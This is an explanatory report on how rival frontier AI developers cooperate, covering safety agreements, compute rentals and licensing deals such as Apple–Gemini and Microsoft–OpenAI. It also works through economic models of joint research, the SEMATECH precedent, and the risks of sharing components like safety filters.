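# Joint development of frontier AI systems by rival companies: governance, shared requirements and safety standards

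## What joint development is and how far rivals have gone

Joint development of an AI system means that two or more independent companies contribute money, computing power, data, staff or tests to one system under an agreement. This report concerns frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, together with the software that runs them. Few companies build them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and SpaceX has made Grok since merging in 2026 with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They compete for the same business customers and the same scarce chips. In 2026 they also signed very large contracts with one another and began to talk about safety. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that by mid-September OpenAI had been working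 on AI safety with its two main competitors for several weeks.

Companies that cooperate on safety, by agreeing on tests or telling one another about accidents, each keep their own model, while companies that train a model jointly share a single product that all of them paid for and each may want to control. Most of the joint work that the leading developers have made public concerns safety or ordinary commerce, and the evidence on joint training comes from other firms.

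### How a frontier model is made

Developing a frontier model starts with computing power, supplied by data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers need it both to train a model, which is a huge one-off computation, and to serve the finished model to millions of people, which takes computing power around the clock and more of it with every new user, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains. A site may suit only one of these jobs. SpaceX ran into transmission delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, to its other sites. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, it then rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and Anthropic uses it mainly to serve Claude's customers. Computing power is the easiest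 resource for rivals to share, because a company can rent a data centre without telling the owner how its model works.

Data comes next and includes text, program code, images, and examples that specialists write to order. Partners can pool it, each contributing what the others lack, but a dataset may also reveal what its owner plans to sell.

In pre-training, the first and usually largest training stage, software feeds the model huge amounts of this material and has it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to make the next predictions slightly better. The resulting base model can continue a text fluently but has few of the behaviors a user would want. Partners can pay for this stage together and each take a copy of the weights. This is a much bigger step than sharing chips, because whoever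 holds the weights can run and alter the model, and no partner can be sure of getting a copy back.

Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers train it further on worked examples and scored attempts at tasks to develop its skills, style of response and safeguards. Partners may separate at this point and each make a different product from the shared base, or they may continue together. The Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies brought together by the chip maker NVIDIA, allows both. According to its announcement, members supply data, tests and expertise for the common model's post-training, and anyone may then specialise the published model (NVIDIA, 2026).

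Companies test the model throughout this process, and more intensively before release. Evaluators give it harmful or misleading requests and check whether it refuses them. Specialist teams also try to get round its safeguards through role-play or persistent questioning, which Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* calls red-teaming. Companies can share the test questions, the results, or varying degrees of access to the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four independent assessors see unfinished versions of its models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Giving a competitor the same access would reveal how OpenAI builds its models.

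Finally, a company can release a model by publishing the weights for anyone to download, or by keeping them private and selling access. A company that keeps the weights private can still let a rival sell access too.

### The ladder of cooperation

Forms of cooperation differ in how much each partner gives up, from arrangements in which every company keeps its own model and plans to those in which only one programme remains. There was at least a partial example of each form in 2026.

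1. Common standards: seven companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text in support of independent assessments and better incident reporting, which the French presidency announced on 9 November, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports.
2. Shared incident reports: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that would, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
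3. Cross-testing, in which one developer tests a rival's model for safety faults with the rival's consent: OpenAI and Anthropic came close to such a deal, by the account in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.
4. Shared computing power: Anthropic took over the entire capacity of Colossus 1 in May, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, as The Standard's *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic* reports.
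5. Licensed models: Google Cloud began in October to offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models to selected business customers, beside Google's own, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Google just made an unexpected AI deal*.
6. A jointly trained model: Mistral AI, a French developer, and NVIDIA are building a base model together as the Nemotron Coalition's first project.
7. A merged programme: SpaceX and xAI became one company early in the year, though Musk controlled both, so the case involves no rivals.

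At the end of 2026, the leading companies are on the lower and middle rungs of cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and are designing the new standards body. The cross-testing deal seems to have failed. Ehsan (2026) says in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that it collapsed at the contracts stage, but he writes for an investors' site and his account needs confirmation. The companies made their firmest commitments with the US government, though each will carry them out separately. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials about the accord on AI safety controls they had signed with the White House. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration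 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Commerce between rivals has gone further than safety work, and it seems to need little goodwill. In February Musk wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization"; three months later he rented it a data centre, as The Standard notes. Anthropic can leave that contract with SpaceX on three months' notice, according to share-offering papers found by Reuters and relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). OpenAI's deal with Google requires more trust. РБК-Украина's *Неожиданный союз конкурентов* reports that all the computation will run on Google's infrastructure, so OpenAI must rely on a competitor's machines to handle its best models. Neither arrangement is joint development in the strict sense, because SpaceX collects rent, Google adds to its catalogue, and the reported terms give neither company a say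 in how its partner builds a model.

A search of the news from October 2026 onward found no case of two top developers training a flagship model together, only hosting deals and safety talks of the kind just described. The search would have missed any unannounced project. The closest case is the Nemotron model, but it is not a close match. Mistral is outside the leading group, NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and NVIDIA puts the first release, Nemotron 4 Super, in early 2027.

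### What draws rivals together and what keeps them apart

Cost is the obvious reason for rivals to share development. Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over ten years, according to 凤凰网, with up to $84.5 billion of that going to SpaceX. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives nearly the same total. Anthropic has rented capacity from its competitors but has kept the training of Claude to itself, so cost alone is probably not enough to make rivals build a model together.

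Rivals also have reason to work together because they duplicate work. Several companies collect similar data, repeat one another's failed experiments and write much the same tests. This affects smaller firms most. The head of Black Forest Labs, an image-model developer in the Nemotron Coalition, said that independent partners could together reach a scale the next generation of models requires. But duplication can be useful, because rival attempts at the same problem may explore different routes, whereas any fault in a shared base model would carry over into every product built on it.

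The first risk to a partner is losing its secrets. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that research ideas, datasets and code are hard to separate from product plans and in-house systems, and give this as one reason open research collaboration between AI companies was so limited.

Joint development also raises the risk of collusion. Competitors who meet to discuss safety could also agree on prices or release dates, which competition law, the law against agreements and conduct that restrict competition, is meant to prevent. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed in September 2026 that the race should slow, critics called it a cartel, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

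Cooperation can also concentrate power without collusion. 李 reports that some in the industry worry the planned standards body will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers who publish their weights. Sharing computing power can have a similar effect. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting capacity to those two companies, and that Musk has warned this might be more profitable than developing new AI of its own. If he is right, SpaceX could stop developing AI and become only a supplier of computing power, leaving the market with one fewer developer.

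### Safety as a collective action problem

The remaining reason to cooperate is that a race puts pressure on safety. Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, made the standard argument for this. In other industries, a company that sells dangerous products loses customers, pays damages or breaks a regulation. They argue that these incentives also exist in AI but are weaker. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer may not know either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and the technology may move faster than the courts.

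When companies are in a race where coming first is worth more than coming second, one company may cut back on safety testing to move faster, which improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut back to catch up, and all of them end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem because every company would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes it does better by defecting. Cooperating here means only keeping investment in safety at an acceptable level, and companies can still compete as hard as they like on everything else.

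The paper turns this into a small game between two companies. Take one of them, and let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other's cooperating. Its payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. It is rational for the company to cooperate when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

Five conditions make that inequality easier to satisfy, one for each quantity in it.

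| Condition | What has to change | Something that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies open their development to inspection |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Buyers pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Joint research makes safety cheaper for the careful company |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | Courts hold a company liable for harm from a rushed product |
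| Shared downside | *d* falls | Regulators fine every company that underinvests |

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4. The company should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If liability law cuts the gain from cheating, *c*, to 6, the threshold drops to one half. If a large prize for coming first raises *c* to 12, the company does better by cheating even when it is certain the other will cooperate, so appeals to trust will fail in such a race until someone changes the payoffs.

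Askell and colleagues derive four strategies from the five conditions. Companies and others can correct false beliefs about the risks and about how far interests conflict, collaborate on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and use rewards or penalties to encourage adherence to safety standards. The joint research they propose includes common benchmarks, datasets for safety work and methods of proving what a system can do, all within competition law. They do not propose jointly training a flagship model, and their argument does not require it. They do cite a 2018 promise by OpenAI that comes close to the top of the ladder. OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

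The argument is theoretical, with no data on AI companies behind it, and it assumes that being first is an advantage. The paper concedes that in many markets latecomers do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. In those markets, the pressure to skimp on safety is weaker. The single-round game is also more pessimistic than real life, where companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad. But very fast progress would remove this restraint, because a company that expects one decisive lead has little reason to care about later rounds. Close competition also increases the danger, since a small saving on safety may then be enough for one company to overtake another.

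The hardest simplification to correct is the assumption that each company can see what the other does. Real safety spending comes in degrees, and an outsider can seldom tell a lean test programme from a negligent one. By October 2026, within weeks of their chiefs endorsing a slower pace, Anthropic had released a new model and OpenAI a new version of ChatGPT, International Business Times reports. The releases may have been defections, or both products may have passed every test that a careful company would run. The September statements defined no level of testing or rate of progress, so a rival deciding whether to reciprocate had no standard for judging the releases.

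## Deciding what to develop together

Rival companies that want to cooperate must decide what to develop together before they can choose a contract. Most would share a safety test more readily than a training method, and economists have a fairly simple account of when that preference also benefits everyone else. It depends on the spillover, the portion of one firm's research benefit that reaches its rivals without payment. Findings spill over when engineers change jobs, a company publishes a paper, or a competitor takes a product apart and copies it.

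Spillovers discourage research because the firm that pays for a discovery gets only part of the benefit. Firms that set their research budgets together can correct for this, since each then takes its partner's gains into account. But firms also do research to take customers from each other, and a joint budget lets them agree to do less of it. Whether joint budgeting increases or reduces research overall depends on how much of the benefit of each firm's research spills over to the other.

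### Two firms and a leak

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, put both effects into one model. Two firms make the same product. Each first decides how much research to do, and then how much to produce. The model needs these symbols:

- *q*ᵢ is the output of firm *i*, and *Q* is the output of both firms together.
- *a* and *b* describe the buyers. The price is *a* − *bQ*, so *a* is the price at which nobody buys, and *b* is how fast the price falls as output grows.
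- *A* is the cost of making one unit before any research.
- *x*ᵢ is firm *i*'s research, measured by how far it lowers the firm's own unit cost.
- *β* is the spillover, between 0 and 1. One unit of research by firm *j* lowers firm *i*'s unit cost by *β*.
- *γ* sets the price of research. An amount *x* costs *γx*²/2, so each further saving is dearer than the last.

Firm *i*'s unit cost is therefore *A* − *x*ᵢ − *βx*ⱼ. Its profit is its sales revenue, less its production costs, less its research bill. The way to solve the model is to start from the end. Once both firms have done their research, each picks its most profitable output given what the other produces, which comes to

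*q*ᵢ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − *β*)*x*ᵢ + (2*β* − 1)*x*ⱼ] / 3*b*

The firms foresee this when they choose their research. If each looks only to its own profit, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)]

If they choose research levels that maximise their combined profit, and afterwards still compete on output, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (1 + *β*)²]

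Take *a* − *A* = 100, *b* = 1 and *γ* = 2, and compare a small leak with a large one.

| | Research per firm | Total output | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 0.2, separate research | 26.3 | 87.7 | 1,231 |
| *β* = 0.2, joint research | 15.9 | 79.4 | 1,323 |
| *β* = 0.8, separate research | 17.5 | 87.7 | 1,616 |
| *β* = 0.8, joint research | 31.3 | 104.2 | 1,736 |

Cooperation cuts research by about two-fifths when the leak is small and raises it by more than three-quarters when the leak is large. The switch comes at *β* = 0.5, where both formulas give 22.2, because of the term (2*β* − 1) in the output equation. When a firm's own unit cost falls by one, its output rises by 2/(3*b*). When its rival's cost falls by one, its output drops by 1/(3*b*), because the cheaper rival takes some of its sales. A unit of research by the rival lowers the rival's cost by one and the firm's own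 cost by *β*, so the firm's output rises overall only if 2*β* is more than 1. Partners take this effect on each other into account, while a firm deciding alone ignores it, so partners do less research when the effect is harmful and more when it is helpful.

As the profit column shows, the firms gain from cooperating in both cases, but when the leak is small, their customers get less output at a higher price. Two rivals' eagerness to do research together is therefore no evidence that their cooperation benefits anyone else.

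The partnership should not extend to the product either. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also model firms that set output jointly, as a monopoly would. At *β* = 0.8, each firm's research rises to 37.8 because the firms keep more of the returns, but total output falls to 84.0, below what they produce without any cooperation.

Joint research in this model means only that the firms set their budgets together. Real partners also exchange results, which raises the leak between them. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in an erratum to the same article, put it at *β* = 1 for firms that merge their laboratories and communicate perfectly. Suppose two firms start at *β* = 0.2, each doing 26.3 units of research on its own, and then pool all their findings. If they also agree on contributions, each does 40. If each chooses its own contribution, it does only 14.3, since it can rely on the other's work. Counting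 what each firm receives from the other, the saving in unit cost is 31.6 before the deal, 80 with agreed contributions and 28.6 without them. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, report the same pattern from later theory, in which a joint venture yields the most when members commit to its funding together, and less than separate laboratories when they do not. Partners who agree to share results should therefore set their contributions in the same agreement.

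### Which AI work leaks

In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin name three things that influence *β*. General, early-stage research leaks more than the development of a particular product. Findings are easier to reuse when rival products are alike. The contract also matters, because members of a partnership learn more than outsiders do. These are only hints, and the estimates below for AI work are judgements, not measurements.

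Safety tests probably have the largest spillover benefits for rivals. A test of whether a model will help someone make a pathogen is useful to every developer in nearly the same form, and the company that invents it gains little advantage. Companies working separately are therefore likely to do too little of this work, and joint funding should increase it. Safeguards have smaller spillovers. Other companies can easily reuse the general method of training a filter against dangerous requests, but the finished filter fits one company's model and customers, and a company may earn something from having a visibly safer product.

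Developers have to separate the security work they share from the work they keep private. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they could develop common standards for protecting model weights while each keeps its actual defences confidential. It gives the example of cryptography, where countries agreed on standards through international bodies but kept running their own secure systems.

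Training methods leak little while they stay secret, so their *β* is low. Companies that set their training research budgets together would then be expected to do less research, which would raise their profits and harm their customers. But secrecy may not hold, because researchers move between laboratories, and joint work would then be better under the formula. Products are the least suitable for joint development, for the reason given in the monopoly case, and competition law also draws a line there.

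A company can do some research jointly with a rival and some on its own. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two rivals that do both at once. In the model, the joint part makes up 20% to 80% of the total and grows with spillovers.

### Where the model fits badly

In the model, both firms survive and each unit of research brings a small gain, unlike in a race with one winner. If the first company to reach some capability takes most of the market, a rival's progress hurts the loser by far more than a few sales, and even a large leak may not make up for that. The model also treats more research as better for society, up to a level that none of the arrangements reaches. Flamm and Wang note that economists studying patent races found that firms can spend too much because each wants to be first. In such a race, an agreement that cut research might benefit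 society, though it is unclear whether rivals could keep to it over repeated rounds.

The two firms in the model are also identical. *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) extended the model to firms of different size. This is closer to a partnership between a leading AI developer and a smaller one, where the leader has more knowledge to leak.

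A problem specific to AI is that safety work can make a model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. Developers count it as a safety technique, but it also makes the assistant more useful. Partners who share such a technique are therefore sharing a training method, even if their agreement describes it as safety work.

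In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how common this overlap is. They combined the scores of a few dozen language models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, into a single capability score per model. Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on well-known safety tests. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which grades conversation, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. They counted anything under 40% as low. The models are old by now and the exact figures will have changed, but partners can still use the method to avoid a mistake they could easily make, paying for "safety progress" that a bigger model would have delivered anyway. A high correlation shows only that a test mostly tracks ability, not that a particular technique raises ability. To find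 that out, a developer has to try the technique and measure the effect, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) advises.

### SEMATECH

The best-studied case of rivals doing research together is SEMATECH, a consortium founded in 1987 by fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, which were losing their market to Japanese firms. The members worked together under contract but remained separate companies. SEMATECH's budget was roughly $200 million a year, and the US Defense Department paid just under half. According to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas. SEMATECH did not design chips and could not sell them, and members were free to spend what they liked in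 their own laboratories.

SEMATECH's founders meant to share manufacturing processes. They planned to spend more than 80% of the budget in-house, on a plant for demonstrating advanced production, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In 1989 an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers. Better processes would be of little use if those suppliers failed, so SEMATECH turned to strengthening the suppliers. By 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, mostly contracts with equipment and materials makers. The plant ran at about 60% of capacity.

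LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing chip processes to giving money to equipment firms. But the shared budget was probably better spent on suppliers. Every member bought equipment from them, so better machines helped all the members without requiring any of them to show the others how it made its own chips.

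The members also learned that they had overrated their secrets. GAO reports that many found they had been protecting similar secrets and having the same problems. By the rough estimate in *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors*, most silicon chipmakers assumed before the mid-1980s that over half of what they knew was proprietary, and most later found that over half could be shared.

In July 1992, GAO reported that American suppliers and chipmakers had stopped losing market share. It expected them to draw level with Japan in equipment by the end of the year, though SEMATECH's original aim had been to lead. Irwin and Klenow warn against crediting SEMATECH with the recovery, because the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had weakened Japanese competition, and the market had moved from memory chips towards processors, which suited American firms.

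They asked a narrower question about how membership affected a company's own research spending. Under what they call the commitment hypothesis, SEMATECH bound members to pay for research they would otherwise have skipped because its benefits leaked to rivals, so spending would rise. Under the sharing hypothesis, members stopped repeating one another's experiments, so spending would fall. If fourteen members of equal size each paid in a dollar and the government matched their dues, each member would get 28 dollars of shared research for its dollar.

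Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales between members and non-members of Sematech. They used the accounts of 71 American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993, a total of 689 yearly observations. The sample included only six of Sematech's fourteen members because it was limited to firms whose main business was chips. After controlling for each firm's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry conditions that year, they found that membership was associated with a drop of about 1.4 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. Based on 1991 sales, this was about $300 million a year, or 9% of the research spending of all the firms in the sample. They concluded that members were getting the same knowledge for less money.

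Flamm and Wang reexamined the data and found several problems. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results in print. One published estimate, a drop of about one percentage point, was practically zero when Flamm and Wang reran the analysis. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make or design semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the estimates still varied widely with the choice of firms and method. They accept that SEMATECH seems to have lowered members' spending somewhat, but the figure of $300 million is too uncertain to rely on.

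For AI, the dispute over what a fall in research spending means matters more than the dispute over its size. If spending did fall, SEMATECH's members may have cut duplicated work. They may also have agreed to compete less hard, at their customers' expense, as partners with low spillovers do in the first pair of rows in the table above. Flamm and Wang raise this second possibility because firms that commit jointly to research can end up doing less of it when spillovers are low. Irwin and Klenow (1996) themselves report in *Sematech* that most knowledge of chip production stays inside the firm that gains it. But SEMATECH never capped what members spent on their own research, which makes an agreement to compete less hard less likely. Sharing can also raise spending. In an example from Flamm and Wang, two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting one of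 their own. Neither can afford to do this alone, but if they split the preliminary costs, both final projects may become worth doing.

SEMATECH's members kept paying after the public subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This is the clearest evidence that SEMATECH was worth the money to them, but it doesn't show that the subsidy was a good use of public money.

SEMATECH is a fair precedent for AI companies sharing tools, tests and standards, but a poor one for training a leading model together. Its members never jointly made a chip to sell. They also had a foreign competitor to unite them and a government paying half the bill. They favoured quick returns, with about 80% of the research money going to projects meant to produce something usable within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

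### One component, one fault

Any shared component, such as a base model, passes its faults on to every partner. Companies that build their own filters make different mistakes, so a trick that defeats one filter may fail against another. If they all use the same filter, the trick works against every company, which gives attackers more reason to look for it. A partner could also plant a fault deliberately. Bucknall and colleagues, writing about rival states, worry that a collaborator might hide a backdoor (a concealed means of access) in jointly built infrastructure or in the tools that check compliance with an agreement.

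The risk of sharing a filter depends on the kind of harm. If five companies each build their own filter, and each filter has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all five are flawed is one in ten billion. If they share one filter with the same 1% chance, it is one in a hundred. Sharing is therefore much worse if the danger is every system failing on the same day. But it is safer if the danger is a criminal who needs only one model to answer him, because the chance that at least one of five separate filters is flawed is about 4.9%, against 1% for the shared one. Real companies read the same papers and hire from the same pool, so their faults are not fully independent, and separate development protects them less than these figures suggest.

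The usual reply to the objection is that a shared component gets more scrutiny. Five companies can afford better engineers than one, and a repair reaches all of them. Bucknall and colleagues propose guarding against planted faults by developing verification tools in the open and paying large rewards to outsiders who find weaknesses. This is persuasive for testing software but less so for a filter, since knowing how it works would help an attacker. A middle course is to share the specification and the tests while each company builds its own version. This saves less money, but for safeguards it is probably worth it.

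### Sorting the work

Partners can use the following steps to sort candidate projects into three groups: *share*, where the partners fund the work and all use the results; *license*, where one company owns the work and the others pay to use it; and *keep*.

1. Break each project into parts. "Biosecurity testing" covers the test questions, the software that runs them and the scores, and the answer may differ for each.
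2. Ask how much rivals would gain if one company did the part alone. Have engineers from each side compare notes in general terms before anyone declares it secret, given how far the chipmakers overestimated theirs. If rivals would get most of the benefit anyway, mark it *share*. If they would get little, mark it *keep* for now.
3. Measure the effect on general ability. Train or run a model with and without the technique and compare its scores on ordinary capability tests. If they rise noticeably, treat the part as a training method and move it to *keep*, unless the partners knowingly want to share the gain.
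4. List what a partner could learn or plant while doing the work. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers may contain hazardous information themselves, so share those only with a few cleared staff.
5. Ask what happens if the part fails everywhere at once. Where that would be worse than scattered failures, share the specification and let each partner build its own.
6. Go back to the parts marked *keep* and look for any that one company has already finished and others could use without seeing how it works, such as a filter that runs on the owner's servers. Mark these *license*. Payment gives the owner the return that a leak would have taken away, so it still has a reason to improve the product.
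7. For everything under *share*, fix each partner's contribution before the work starts.

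## Choosing the form of a private partnership

Once rivals have sorted their projects, they need a legal form for the ones they won't keep to themselves. Under a licence, one firm uses technology that another owns. A consortium such as SEMATECH joins several firms by contract alone. A joint company is a separate firm that the partners set up and own to do the shared work. Projects marked *license* fit a licence, and those marked *share* could fit either a consortium or a joint company.

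Partners should compare the forms by asking who pays, who owns the weights, who may use and alter them, who decides, and what happens when a partner leaves. For a licence, the answers are usually simple. The owner pays for training, recovers some of the cost in fees, keeps the weights and decides alone what to build next. The licensee may use or alter only what the contract lists, and normally loses that right when the contract ends. A consortium has no usual answers because it has no shared company to own anything or hold a vote, so its members have to set out each answer in writing. For a joint company, company law supplies many of the answers. The partners contribute money or goods in return for shares, the company owns the weights, a board decides, and a partner who wants to leave sells its shares.

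Leaving a partnership is harder to arrange when the shared asset is an AI model than it is in most industries, because each partner can keep a full copy of the weights, whereas partners who share a factory only have to settle who gets it. Even a licensee that deletes its copy may still have smaller models that it trained on the original's outputs.

### Apple and Google: building on a licensed model

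Apple and Google compete in phones, operating systems and digital assistants. In a joint statement of 12 January 2026, published by Google (2026), they announced a multi-year collaboration. Google's Gemini models and cloud technology would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's Foundation Models, which run Siri and the other AI features on Apple devices. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Apple first tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites an unnamed source who said the deal is not exclusive, and repeats earlier estimates that Apple will pay about $1 billion. CMOtech notes that the companies disclosed neither the financial terms nor the governance of the deal.

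The best account of what Apple received comes from The Information, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026). Google gave Apple "complete access" to Gemini inside Google's data centres. Apple can edit the model to answer as Apple wants, and can use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Apple has Gemini perform tasks and write out its reasoning, then trains a smaller model on both the answers and the reasoning. The smaller model comes close to Gemini's performance on those tasks with much less computing power, and can run on a phone without an internet connection.

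Apple does a good deal of work itself. It says its engineers post-trained the new models, first on worked examples and then through several rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better attempts at a task. They also compressed the models to run efficiently on the intended chips. There are five models, two for devices and three for servers.

Accounts differ on how much of Gemini is in these models. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* says all five were distilled from unspecified Gemini models. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* says that Apple trained the server models on its own data and then refined them with data from Google's best models. NVIDIA, which supplies some of the chips, calls them "custom-built by Apple and Google". The difference could become expensive if the partners fall out. If Apple used only Gemini's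 answers, it has its own weights and needs only the contractual right to keep using them. If any of its models started from Gemini's weights, Google would have a stronger claim to them. The companies have not said who owns the finished models or what Apple may keep when the agreement ends. Other partners should settle both points before distillation begins, because nobody can remove the teacher model's contribution afterwards.

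Smaller requests run on the user's device, and harder ones go to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple designed to keep users' data private on its servers. In June Apple (2026) extended the system to Google Cloud, the first time it had used another company's data centres. Apple optimised its AFM 3 Cloud Pro model for NVIDIA chips and the other four models for its own chips, so Cloud Pro is presumably the one that runs at Google. CIO Dive lists the security hardware there, including a Google chip called Titan and NVIDIA and Intel processors that shield data during processing. This arrangement means Apple does not have to rely only on Google's promise not to access its users' data.

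Hardware can't protect Apple from changes in Gemini. Google tuned Gemini for chat and coding, and MacRumors reports that this has already caused Apple some trouble. A licensee can ask for a different emphasis, but the owner has its own customers to satisfy. Apple also has a team working on models separate from Gemini, which duplicates effort but gives Apple an alternative if Google raises the price or develops Gemini in ways that don't suit Apple.

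### Microsoft and OpenAI: a licence tied to an uncertain event

Microsoft and OpenAI sell AI to many of the same businesses, and each depends heavily on the other. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and later became its exclusive cloud provider, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). By October 2025, when the companies signed a new agreement, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion (Fortune, 2025).

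Until then, much of the bargain depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI publicly defined as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. OpenAI alone could decide when it had built AGI, which might have allowed it to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The definition doesn't specify which tasks count or how the system must perform them, so two honest people could apply it to the same model and disagree.

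The October agreement kept AGI as a trigger but required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) set out what depended on it:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI. So would the exclusive right of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to host OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model.
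- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, computing thresholds would apply to the resulting models. The thresholds were well above the size of the systems then used for training.

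Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models and products lasted through 2032 whatever the panel decided. It included models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not specify. Microsoft would keep its rights to model weights, model designs and the code for running and adapting models after it lost access to the research methods. OpenAI counted models meant only for internal use or research among those methods, so Microsoft's access to them would end earlier too. Other licensors could also end access to research methods first, because a customer can run a product with the weights and would need the methods only to build a rival to it.

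Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and OpenAI became free to develop some products with third parties and publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's computing contracts first, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

The expert panel would have the last word, but the announcement did not name its members or give the definition they would apply. As announced, the panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so Microsoft apparently could not ask for a ruling itself. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report, which neither company has confirmed, that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If that revenue were $50 billion a year, a ruling twelve months earlier or later would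 be worth about $10 billion to one partner or the other. The losing side would therefore have a strong reason to challenge the panel's decision in court.

OpenAI and Microsoft first fell out over cloud exclusivity. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud rival, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI and Amazon relied on the distinction between stateless and stateful systems. Microsoft's Azure had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's *stateless* API, which treats each request as if it were the first. An AI agent working through a long task needs a *stateful* environment, which records what the agent has already done. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that building such an environment with Amazon fell outside Microsoft's exclusive right, though Azure would still handle the individual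 requests to OpenAI's models.

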